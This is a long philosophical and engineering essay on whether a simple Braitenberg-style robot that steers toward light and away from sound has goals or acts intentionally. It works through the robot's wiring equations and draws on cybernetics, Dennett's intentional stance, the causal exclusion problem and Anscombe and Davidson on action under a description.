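# How a simple sensor-driven device can have goals without being alive

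## The robot, its wiring and the question

Goal-directed behaviour tends toward some end and adjusts when something gets in its way. A cat stalking a bird shows it, and so, apparently, does a torpedo following a ship. Philosophers and biologists first studied such behaviour in living things, but since the 1940s engineers have built machines with very few parts that behave in much the same way. These machines sharpen an old puzzle, because they are not alive and a complete list of their parts would include no wish or purpose. Philosophers of action, engineers and theorists of life disagree about whether such a machine can still have goals and whether it ever does anything on purpose.

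A two-wheeled robot that steers toward light and away from sound is about the simplest machine that raises the problem. It has two light sensors and two microphones wired directly to its motors, and no computer, map or memory. The design follows Valentino Braitenberg, an Italian neuroscientist who described a series of imaginary vehicles of this kind in his 1984 book *Vehicles*.

### The wiring

The robot has a light sensor and a microphone at each front corner. Its two back wheels each have their own motor, and a battery powers both motors. The wires from the light sensors cross over, so the left light sensor speeds up the right wheel and the right light sensor speeds up the left wheel. The wires from the microphones run straight back, so each microphone speeds up the wheel on its own side. Braitenberg called the vehicle with crossed wires 2b and the one with straight wires 2a. This robot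 combines the two on one chassis.

When one wheel runs faster than the other, the robot turns toward the side of the slower wheel. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right one, so the right wheel speeds up more and the robot turns left, toward the lamp. If a loudspeaker is in the same spot instead, the left wheel speeds up more and the robot turns right, away from the noise.

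Three equations describe all of this:

left wheel speed = v0 + a × (right light) + b × (left sound)

right wheel speed = v0 + a × (left light) + b × (right sound)

turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) / wheel gap

Here v0 is the speed of both wheels in darkness and silence, and a and b set how much speed each unit of light or sound adds. The wheel gap is the distance between the wheels. A positive turning rate means a left turn.

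Suppose v0 is 0.05 metres per second, a is 0.02, b is 0.015 and the gap between the wheels is 0.10 metres. A lamp and a loudspeaker both stand to the left, so the light sensors read 6 on the left and 4 on the right, and the microphones read 3 on the left and 1 on the right. The left wheel then runs at 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.175 metres per second and the right wheel at 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.015 = 0.185. Dividing the difference of 0.01 metres per second by the gap shows that the robot turns left, towards the lamp, at 0.1 radians per second, or about six degrees per second. The table adds two variations with the same lamp, one without sound and one with a louder sound on the left.

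| Case | Light, left / right | Sound, left / right | Left wheel (m/s) | Right wheel (m/s) | Turning rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and loudspeaker | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.1 (left) |
| Lamp only | 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.4 (left) |
| Lamp and louder loudspeaker | 6 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 0.205 | 0.185 | −0.2 (right) |

In silence the robot turns toward the lamp four times as fast. With the louder sound it turns right, away from the loudspeaker and away from the lamp too. Subtracting one wheel equation from the other makes the reason plain:

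turning rate = [a × (left light − right light) − b × (left sound − right sound)] / wheel gap

The base speed v0 has dropped out, so only the differences between left and right matter. The lamp contributes 0.4 to the left in every case. The loudspeaker contributes 0.3 to the right at its lower volume and 0.6 at its higher one. The two cancel when the left microphone reads about 3.7. No component compares the light with the noise, though an observer might say that the robot gives up on the light once the noise gets bad enough. The two influences meet only at the motors, and the robot turns because one wheel runs a little faster than the other, without any wire carrying a signal for "turn left".

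The readings do not stay put, of course, since the robot's own turning alters them. As it swings toward the lamp, the two light readings draw level and the turn dies away. If someone knocks its nose to the right, the left reading rises again and the robot swings back. Rañó, in *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, worked this out for a vehicle with a single stimulus, taking it for simplicity to turn on the spot. For the crossed wiring the result comes to

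turning rate = k × sin(angle from the robot's nose to the lamp)

where k is larger when the light changes more steeply from place to place, when the sensors sit farther apart relative to the wheel gap, and when each unit of light adds more speed. The sine is zero for two headings, straight at the lamp and straight away from it. Only the first is stable: a small error to either side produces a turn that reduces the error, whereas a robot facing exactly away from the lamp will, after the slightest nudge, come all the way round. Straight wiring puts a minus sign in front of k, and the two headings trade places. The robot then settles with its back to the loudspeaker. (One sentence in the paper assigns these headings to the wrong vehicles, but the signs in its equations settle the matter.)

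A stable heading does not mean that the vehicle will stop. In the full model, where the vehicle also moves forward, Rañó found that 2b has no stable resting point and keeps wandering around its workspace. Vehicle 2a does come to rest at the outer edge, where the stimulus is weakest, provided that its wheels stop turning there. The robot's wheels never stop, because v0 is above zero, so it steers toward light but does not come to the light and stay. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, the mathematician Scott Hotton and the cognitive scientist Jeff Yoshimi filled 250 pages with the spirals, meanders and other paths that such vehicles can trace, even with so few wires.

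### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a mechanism like this has a purpose is older than Braitenberg's vehicles. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a definition of purpose that applies to both animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, counts the paper among the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. He traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

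"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next, so that errors shrink.

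In their examples, a clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands move toward no final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but nothing in how it works depends on hitting anything, and someone can fire it at random. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. They also consider a machine that cannot sense light but has been set to run into a luminous object. It may well hit the lamp, but if someone moves the lamp after the start, no signal reaches the machine to change its course. The robot would follow the lamp. An observer can therefore check for feedback by moving the lamp, without opening the case. This fits their approach, which was to study behaviour through inputs and outputs and leave internal structure aside.

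In their classification, the robot's behaviour is active because its battery supplies the energy and the light only regulates it. The behaviour is also purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive. It is non-predictive because the robot steers by where the light is now, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be. This puts the robot in the same class as an amoeba following a stimulus.

The sound half of the wiring fits the paper's account of feedback less neatly, because all the paper's examples are pursuits, in which signals come from the thing pursued, while the robot's microphones pick up signals from something it moves away from. One can still name a final condition, with the loudspeaker directly behind the robot, and the robot corrects its errors with respect to that condition. Feedback can also fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-following machine that overshoots,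 receives a stronger correction, overshoots farther the other way and ends up missing its target. They compare it with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. A robot with slow motors and a large value of *a* could do the same, and it would be odd to conclude that it had lost its goal, since only something with a goal can fail to reach it.

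The weak point in the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted", which doesn't specify who does the interpreting or on what grounds. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the definition is vague and responds by pointing to voluntary action in people, where it takes purpose to be a physiological fact: a person who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate instructions. That may well be right about people, but it doesn't apply to the robot, which has only wiring from sensor to wheel and nothing that selects a purpose. For machines the case has to rest on feedback alone, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether feedback is enough.

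### Fear and aggression

Braitenberg gave his vehicles characters. He called Vehicle 2a a coward because it speeds up near a source and turns away until it reaches a place where the stimulus is weaker. He called Vehicle 2b aggressive because it turns toward the source and hits it at speed. In his terms, the robot is aggressive toward lamps and afraid of loudspeakers.

He was describing how people react when they watch the vehicles, not claiming to have put an emotion into the wires. They will be tempted to use psychological words, he wrote, though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". This could be a warning against reading too much into simple mechanisms, or a suggestion that the psychology of animals might turn out to be more wiring of the same sort. The second interpretation better fits the book's stated aim, which Shalizi quotes in a review, to "let the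 problem of mind dissolve in your mind".

Braitenberg said that vehicles 2a and 2b both *dislike* their sources, and that 2b charges as if to destroy what it dislikes, though most people who saw the robot drive at a lamp would say that it likes light. He kept "love" for a vehicle whose wires slow the wheels down, so that it comes to rest facing the source. The path toward the lamp is compatible with both affection and hatred, and only a further fact, such as what the robot does when it gets close, gives any reason to prefer one word to the other. Even that fact is weak evidence here, since the robot speeds up near the lamp simply because more light means more speed. "It steers toward the light" is true in either case. A claim that the robot has goals therefore requires much less than a claim that it has feelings, and Braitenberg's emotional vocabulary shouldn't be used to support it.

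### Four words and three claims

In philosophy, *intentionality* means being about something or directed at it. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a fear of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin for aiming or stretching toward. What a thought is about need not exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, and a person can search a house for a lamp that was never there, though such a lamp can't light up a sensor. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do. If he was right, asking whether the robot's sensor readings are *about* the lamp means asking whether the robot has a mind.

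An *intentional action* is something done on purpose, such as walking to a barber's shop to get a haircut. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears. So even if some state of the robot is directed at the light, it doesn't follow that the robot turns left on purpose. According to the most widely held theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, a movement is an intentional action because mental states of the right kind cause it. In the version that Donald Davidson made famous, these are a desire for some end and a belief about how to get it. The robot is a poor candidate by that standard. Davidson thought that desires and beliefs require language, which would also rule out cats.

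As a starting definition, a *goal* is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, with corrections when something disturbs it. This is close to the 1943 definition and doesn't mention minds or life. Some philosophers think it is far too broad, and that a goal must be something the system represents or something that matters to it.

*Agency* is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal by one's own activity, though usage varies widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that in a very broad sense, anything that changes something else is an agent, while in the sense most common among philosophers, only a being that can act intentionally is one. There is room for other senses between these two. The encyclopedia's entry on action, for example, holds that ants building a nest act in a sense in which fire burning a log does not. The robot is no more alive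 than the fire, but its steering resembles what the ants do. Much of the disagreement is about which of these likenesses matters more.

Three claims about the robot are in dispute: that it has goals, that its movements are intentional relative to a functional description of it, and that neither of these requires it to be alive.

On the thin definition of a goal, the robot seems to have at least one already, because it turns to face the lamp and does so again after a knock. Anyone who denies that it has goals must say what more a goal requires. Those who accept that it has a goal still have to say which one. "Facing the light", "reaching the light" and "hitting the lamp" all fit the robot's approach, and it is not obvious that anything in the wiring makes one of them *the* goal.

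The claim about intentional movement is stronger and depends heavily on its qualifying phrase. A functional description covers what the robot's parts do for the whole, such as detecting light or steering toward it. A causal description covers only voltages, motors and the laws that link them. Philosophers of action generally accept that a single event can be intentional under one description but not another. The proposal is that the robot's left turn is intentional when described as a turn toward the light, but not when described as a speed difference of a centimetre per second between two wheels. Whether this is a discovery about the robot or only about the description depends partly on what one thinks is the purpose of calling a movement intentional. Daniel Dennett ties such ascriptions to successful prediction, and on his view nothing obvious prevents the robot's movement from counting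 as intentional. Realists about the mind require internal states with the right content, so they will ask which of the robot's states, if any, have content.

The objection to the claim about life comes largely from theorists who start from autopoiesis, the continual self-production of living cells. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency summarises, offer an account of "minimal agency" that requires no mental states, so the robot's lack of beliefs would not count against it. But the account does require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this requirement, while no artificial system they knew of did. The robot doesn't meet it either, because someone else built its chassis and charges its battery, and it can sit switched off on a shelf for years without changing much.

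## The same robot described as a mechanism and as perceiving and acting

The robot turns left at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second when the lamp is ahead and to the left and the room is silent. An engineer with a voltmeter could trace the signals behind that turn from the photocells through the wires to the wheels. Someone watching from across the room would probably say that the robot noticed the light and steered toward it. The table compares the two accounts, using the light readings and wheel speeds from the earlier example.

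| Stage | Causal description | Functional description |
|---|---|---|
| Light arrives | The left photocell receives 6 units of light and the right one 4, and each puts out a matching voltage | The robot detects a light on its left |
| Current flows | The left photocell's voltage speeds up the right motor, and the right photocell's speeds up the left motor | What the robot detects guides its steering |
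| Wheels turn | The right wheel runs at 0.170 m/s and the left at 0.130 | The robot steers left |
| Chassis rotates | A difference of 0.04 m/s across a gap of 0.10 m gives 0.4 rad/s | The robot turns toward the light |

The two descriptions do not match part for part. Neither photocell alone can detect that a light is on the left, since a brighter lamp straight ahead could also give the left photocell a reading of 6. Only the two readings together indicate direction, and no component computes the difference between them. Similarly, whether a rotation is a turn toward the lamp or away from it depends on which side the lamp is on. The functional description has to mention the lamp, while the causal one can be limited to what happens inside the robot.

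### What counts as perceiving and acting

A state of the robot counts as perceiving if it varies with something outside the robot and guides what the robot does. The chassis temperature doesn't count, because it rises under the lamp but the steering doesn't depend on it. The base speed v0 doesn't count either, because it affects every movement but stays the same whatever is outside. If someone cuts the wire behind the left photocell, the voltage there will still vary with the light, but it will no longer count as perceiving because it no longer guides anything. Dennett (1981) takes the same view of representation in *True Believers*, where an inner state represents something only through its role in regulating behaviour.

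A movement counts as acting if it comes from guidance of this kind. Suppose the lamp is straight ahead, so both wheels run at the same speed, and somebody kicks the robot so that its nose swings left at 0.4 radians per second. This would look just like the wired turn in a film that left out the lamp and the foot. But the wired turn would have gone right if the lamp had been on the right, whereas the kick would have sent the nose left wherever the lamp was. The kicked turn is therefore something that happens to the robot, not something it does. The robot acts again a moment later, when it steers back toward the lamp.

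Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a mouse to make a similar point against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict what animals do as bodily responses to physical stimuli. Suppose we train a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then move the bar an inch farther away. If the training had tied a stimulus to a set of bodily motions, the mouse would take its four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Everyone expects it to take a fifth step, so they are predicting an action and not just a motion. The robot passes this test because it turns for longer when the lamp is farther round to the left. A robot that turned left for one second whenever a lamp came on would fail, even if one second was sometimes the right length.

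These criteria are easy to meet, and some writers require more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the *efference copy*, an idea that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. When motor centres send out a command to move, they also produce a copy of it, which lets the brain anticipate the effects of the movement without waiting for the senses. The robot has no such copy, so when its light readings change, its circuit cannot distinguish its own turning from a movement of the lamp. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by a related capacity, the ability to model what would happen if the agent acted in one way or another. That definition admits artificial agents, so it would exclude the robot for being too simple rather than for being a machine.

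Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, object on other grounds. They deny that every control system is a mind, and they argue that agency makes sense only from the first person, as a matter of consciousness and experience. They discuss only organisms and don't expect any single argument to convert people who disagree. By their own account, though, nervous systems began as circuits that moved animals in response to light and chemicals, which is close to what the robot's wiring does. Their objection is a reason not to call the robot a mind, but the two criteria don't require it to be one. They distinguish the wired turn from the kick, but they don't show that the robot perceives as a cat does.

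### What each description predicts and misses

If the right motor burns out, the right wheel stops while the left one still runs at 0.130 metres per second, so the turning rate becomes (0 − 0.130) / 0.10 = −1.3 radians per second. The robot swings right, away from the lamp, more than three times as fast as it had been turning toward it. Someone who knew only that the robot detects lights and steers toward them would predict a turn in the wrong direction. Dennett's general rule is that people can predict a breakdown only if they know the thing's physical state, unless a designer planned the breakdown.

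The functional description is incomplete even when everything works. "It steers toward light and away from sound" doesn't specify how fast the robot turns, or which way it goes when the lamp and the loudspeaker are on the same side.

The causal description has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the robot's particular parts. Suppose someone replaces the photocells with a camera and a chip that finds the brightest patch in the picture, and the wheels with six legs. The equations no longer apply, because there are no photocell readings to put into them and no distance between wheels to divide by, so the engineer has to work out new ones. The description "it steers toward light" still holds, and so do most predictions based on it, such as that the robot will follow the lamp if the lamp moves.

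Replacing the robot's photocells with heat sensors, while keeping the wires, motors and wheels, changes its function but little of its mechanism. The same equations apply with "heat" in place of "light", but the robot now steers toward radiators. The mechanical description therefore groups the original robot with the heat-seeker, which has nearly the same circuit, while the functional description groups it with the legged robot, which has the same function but hardly any of the same mechanism. This difference is a good reason to think that the functional description is more than a loose way of talking about voltages.

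Dennett makes much the same point with a stockbroker. He imagines Martians whose physics is good enough to predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

### Three stances

A *stance*, in Dennett's sense, is a strategy for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one determines the thing's physical state and applies the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, one ignores what the thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, one has to return to the physical stance to predict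 what it will do. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

The main example in the 1971 paper is a chess computer. Someone repairing it takes the physical stance, and someone redesigning it takes the design stance. Its opponent does best to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be. Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. A player who refuses on principle to take the intentional stance will probably lose, but isn't making a mistake about the machine.

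The causal description of the robot belongs to the physical stance. The functional description belongs to the design stance because it gives each part a job, and we predict the robot's behavior by assuming that the parts do their jobs. The photocells detect light, and the crossed wires turn the robot toward it. Dennett points out that the notion of a function is already "purpose-relative", so the functional description involves some kind of purpose even though it doesn't mention beliefs. In an intentional description, the robot wants to reach the light, believes that the light is on the left, and turns left for that reason. We can predict this turn correctly from any of the three stances.

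### From what the parts do to what the robot seeks

"It steers toward light" can describe either the job of the wiring or the aim of the robot, so it is easy to slide from the design stance to the intentional one without noticing. But having a function doesn't in general imply having an aim. An alarm clock isn't seeking anything, even though every gear in it has a function.

Dennett justifies the step by its success in prediction. He counts as a believer any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and he sees that this could make everything a believer. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. He answers that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

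The intentional stance works better for the robot than for the lectern. Someone who had never seen the robot's wiring could suppose that it wants to reach the light, and correctly predict what it will do after the lamp moves or a knock turns it aside. But the design stance gives the same predictions with less effort, and where their predictions differ, the intentional stance is less accurate. If a sheet of glass stands between the robot and the lamp, someone taking the intentional stance would expect the robot to go round it, as a rational agent that wanted to reach the lamp would. Instead, once the robot faces the lamp squarely, it will push against the glass until its battery runs down.

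One could rescue the prediction by supposing that the robot doesn't know about glass, then that it can't learn from failure, and so on. Dennett says that as one removes more and more of what a rational agent would know or infer, one ends up predicting from the design stance. With the robot this happens almost at once, so the intentional stance may give reliable predictions of its behaviour in an open room, but not many.

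Dennett probably wouldn't exclude the robot for that reason. He accepts a thermostat as a minimal case, and holds that there is "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a system that really represents the world. But he credits the thermostat with very little. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. Its state is about a particular boiler only because it is attached to that boiler. The heat-sensor swap shows that the robot is similar. Its circuit registers more of *something* on the left, and that something is light only because the sensors are photocells. Dennett thinks the states of a machine with several senses and many ways of moving would be about something more definite, because the machine would be much harder to transfer to another job.

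A more modest justification for the step relies on the thin definition of a goal, which requires self-correcting behaviour but no beliefs. Whether the robot has a goal in this sense depends on how the whole robot moves in its surroundings, and a list of what its parts do is not enough to establish it. On the floor, the robot tends to turn toward the lamp. If someone puts it on a stand so that its wheels spin in the air, the photocells, wires and motors all still work, but the robot no longer turns. "The robot seeks the light" therefore adds a testable claim to the functional description, without implying that the robot wants or believes anything.

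Dennett also gives a reason to be careful with words like "signal" and "message". He compares using them to taking out a loan of intelligence, because a message needs a reader, and a theory that never explains the reader assumes a little man inside. The theorist can remove that assumption by replacing the reader with machinery. The robot already has this machinery, since the left photocell's "message" runs down a wire and speeds up a wheel. So it is harmless to say that the robot detects the light. But if the machinery accounts for everything the robot does, one may wonder whether detecting the light plays any part in causing it.

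### Whether perceiving does any work

Philosophers call this the exclusion problem, and they usually raise it about minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, the older puzzle was how an immaterial mind could move a body. Most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial minds, so they now ask how mental *properties* could be relevant to what a body does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as four principles that are each plausible but seem unable to be true together. For the robot they come to this:

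1. Detecting a light on the left causes the robot to turn.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the turn, this is the voltages and their effect on the motors.
3. Detecting a light on the left is not the same thing as having those voltages.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent processes happen to converge on it, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match falls into the rubbish.

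The exception doesn't help, because detecting isn't a second process running alongside the voltages. One of the principles must therefore be rejected. Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher who did most to develop the argument, used it against people who want to keep the first three.

In some ways the objection is stronger against the robot than against a person. The case for the second principle in people rests on conservation laws and the progress of neuroscience, whereas anyone can inspect the robot's circuit. Some of the usual reasons for insisting on the first principle also don't apply to the robot. One is that without mental causes nobody would be morally responsible for anything, but nobody holds the robot responsible anyway. We would therefore lose little by saying that the robot's detecting does nothing. But philosophers also debate whether the argument extends to biology, geology and economics.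 If it does, a heart's pumping would do nothing to move the blood that the heart's molecules hadn't already done.

The quickest reply is to give up the third principle and say that, in this robot, detecting a light on the left is the same thing as the left photocell's voltage being higher than the right one's, so there is one cause with two names. This is more tempting for the robot than for people, because one of the main arguments against such identities appeals to subjective experience, and there is no evidence that the robot has any. The other main argument still applies, because the robot with the camera also detects lights on its left and has no photocells, so the identity can't hold for detecting in general. Someone who cares only about this robot could accept this limit, but couldn't then explain what the two robots have in common.

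List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, attack the fourth principle. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference to its effect. F makes a difference to G if, across all relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent. They borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but its being red makes the difference, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

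List and Menzies apply the same test to experiments at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded from individual neurons in monkeys. The group's program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate. List and Menzies argue that if one sequence had not occurred, another that encoded the same intention would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. They conclude that the intention, rather than the particular sequence, caused the reach.

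For the robot, the answer depends on which effect one asks about. In a silent room, with everything working, the test gives these results:

| Effect | What makes the difference |
|---|---|
| The robot turns left | The left light reading is higher than the right |
| The robot turns left at 0.4 rad/s | The left reading is higher by exactly 2 |
| The wheels run at 0.130 and 0.170 m/s | The readings are exactly 6 and 4 |

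Readings of 7 and 5 would also have turned the robot left at the same rate, so the exact readings make no difference to the turn. They do affect the exact wheel speeds, and "it detected a light on the left" is too imprecise to identify the cause of those speeds. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level cause sometimes excludes a lower-level one, sometimes the reverse happens, and sometimes both are causes. If they are right about causation, whether one cause excludes the other depends on the system and can't be settled by reflecting on the concept of a cause.

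However, the circuit can also be described in less detail, as in "the left reading is higher than the right". In the robot as built, this is true in the same nearby situations as "the robot detects a light on its left", so both descriptions pass the test and neither excludes the other. The functional description does better only if the relevantly similar situations include robots with cameras, which turn left without any photocell voltage. Someone who wants to know why light-seeking machines of very different construction all turn toward lamps has good reason to include them, while a technician tuning this one robot does not.

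Kim wouldn't have accepted the test. He understood causation as production, in which one thing brings another about, and he thought this a stronger relation than dependence. The current in the motors produces the turn in this sense, and detecting adds nothing to that production. List and Menzies complain that nobody has properly explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, it allows absurd causes. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does. This is a fair objection to defining production as sufficiency, but it is less convincing against the idea of one thing bringing another about, which a motor turning a wheel illustrates well enough.

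Another reply concedes to Kim that the voltages cause the movement. It treats the voltages and the detecting as belonging to two explanations of one event, not as rival causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists a similar reply, the "dual explanandum strategy", in which the two explanations account for different things. For example, the voltages explain why the robot rotated left at 0.4 radians per second. They don't by themselves explain why it turned *toward the lamp*, because a mirror could have reflected the same light onto the photocells from a lamp somewhere else, and the voltages and the rotation would have been the same.

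Kim's own work suggests an answer. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a passage in which he describes one sense in which an explanation is complete: it specifies a sufficient set of causal conditions for whatever it explains. By that standard, adding the lamp's position and the light's path to the voltages gives a complete physical explanation of the turn toward the lamp as well. The functional explanation supplies no missing cause, but we learn from it that the robot would still have turned toward the lamp with a camera instead of its eyes or legs instead of wheels. Even a complete list of this robot's voltages wouldn't show that. Someone who explains the turn functionally need not claim that detecting the lamp adds anything to the force on the wheels.

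## Acting intentionally under one description and not another

Suppose the lamp stands against the east wall of a room and the robot is driving toward it. The robot is approaching the lamp, approaching the brighter side of the room, nearing the east wall and draining its battery. All four descriptions are true of the same movement. Yet most people would say the robot was trying to reach the light, and nobody would say it was trying to drain its battery. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson addressed the same pattern in human action by arguing that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

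### One action, many descriptions

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told the man so. The people in the house lead a murderous government, and the poisoner hopes that better men will take over once they are dead. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, its muscles contract, its shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

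If we ask the man why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and an intention with which he does it. But if we ask why he is beating out that rhythm, he will probably say that he didn't know he was. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page that reprints the passage, treats this reply as a refusal of the question, whereas "to bring good men into power" would have answered it. So the man is pumping on purpose but not beating out the rhythm on purpose, although he does both with the same strokes of his arm.

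A person can know that a description is true of what he is doing without acting intentionally under it. Anscombe considers a man who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his usual job. He hasn't given a reason for poisoning anyone, so his answer isn't the kind that would make the poisoning intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. She argues, too, that when we call an action intentional, we aren't mentioning any extra feature that it has at the time. If she is right, it would be a mistake to search for an ingredient called intention in the robot's circuit or in the man's arm or brain.

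In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson says the man need only have done one thing, which has four descriptions. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson added that an action that is not intentional under one description is intentional under another. Alerting the prowler was still the man's action, though he didn't do it on purpose, because it was the same event as flipping the switch, which he did on purpose.

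This can look like a contradiction, because if flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, whatever is true of one must be true of the other, yet only flipping the switch seems intentional. *Actions* (2011), a blog post about the problem, explains how Anscombe's paper "Under a Description" (1979) avoids it. The phrase "under a description" modifies "intentional", not the action. There is one action, which is intentional-as-a-switch-flipping but not intentional-as-a-prowler-alerting. In the same way, one woman can be good as a pianist and bad as a driver.

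The robot's movement could likewise be directed at the brighter side but not at the east wall, even though the two are in the same place.

### Why names cannot be swapped

In most sentences, we can replace one name for a thing with another without making a true sentence false. If the robot hits the lamp, and the lamp is the most expensive thing in the room, then the robot hits the most expensive thing in the room. But the same replacement can make a report of what someone is trying to do false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally, though the man was his father.

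Davidson's account of reasons explains why. A reason explains an action by identifying a feature that the agent wanted an action to have and believed this one had. The man at the switch wanted to do something that would turn on the light. Any of countless ways of doing so would have satisfied him, so he didn't want one particular event with all its details, which included alerting the prowler. When we call the event "alerting the prowler" instead of "flipping the switch", we refer to the same event but mention a feature that had nothing to do with why he acted.

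In a 1965 paper on perception, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), Anscombe lists three connected features of intention. Only some true descriptions of what people do describe what they intended. What they intend can be indefinite, since someone can mean to put a book on the table without meaning to put it in any particular spot there. And what they intend may not happen, as with a slip of the pen.

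The same paper describes a man who aims at what he takes to be a stag and shoots his father. "He aimed at his father" is true if it means that his father was in his line of fire, and false if it means that he was trying to hit his father. Anscombe calls the stag the *intentional object* of his aiming and the father its *material object*. When there is no stag, we find the material object by looking for another description under which he was aiming, one that fits something really there. For instance, he was aiming at a dark patch against the leaves, and the patch was his father's hat with his father's head in it. If he had hallucinated the whole scene, his aiming would have had no material object, even if the bullet had hit his father.

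"The robot steers toward the lamp" is ambiguous in the same way. It is true if we use it to say what stands at the end of the robot's path. It may be false if we use it to say what guides the robot, since something other than a lamp might have guided it just as well. A report of the robot's goal, like a report of a man's, can therefore become false when we replace one correct name with another, though this doesn't show that the robot has intentions.

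### Finding the description that the steering follows

We can ask the man at the pump what he is doing and why, but with the robot we have to experiment. The four descriptions are hard to tell apart because the light, the lamp and the wall all lie in the same direction. We therefore take two descriptions that imply the same direction, change the room so that they imply different ones, and see which way the robot steers. The table applies this test to the original four descriptions and adds one about warmth, since the lamp also gives off heat.

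| Change | What the robot does | Description it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Move the lamp to the west wall | Turns west | Nearing the east wall |
| Supply power by cable, so the battery stays full | Steers as before | Draining the battery |
| Switch off the lamp and put a covered heater on the left | Drives straight on | Approaching warmth |
| Screen off the lamp and let a mirror on the north wall reflect its light | Turns north and pushes against the glass | Approaching the lamp |

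"Approaching the brighter side" survives all of these, but it combines two ideas, pointing toward the light and getting closer to it. We can separate them by putting the robot on a conveyor belt, facing the lamp. If both light readings are 5, its wheels drive it forward at 0.05 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.15 metres per second. If the belt runs backwards at 0.20, the robot drifts away from the lamp at 0.05 metres per second. A system that corrected its distance would speed up, but the robot slows down, because the light gets weaker as it drifts back and weaker light means slower wheels. Yet if someone knocks its nose aside, it still swings back toward the lamp. The wiring corrects the robot's heading but not its distance. Since the thin definition of a goal requires correction, the robot's goal is to face the light, not to reach the lamp or hit it. Those usually happen because its wheels keep turning while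 it faces the lamp.

Suppose we stick a piece of grey film over the robot's left photocell, so that the left reading falls by a fifth. With the lamp straight ahead, the readings are now 4 and 5 instead of 5 and 5, and the turning rate is 0.02 × (4 − 5) / 0.10 = −0.2 radians per second. The robot turns right, away from the lamp, until the two readings are equal, which happens with the lamp a little to its left. The robot still steers to make the two readings equal, but doing so no longer makes it face the light.

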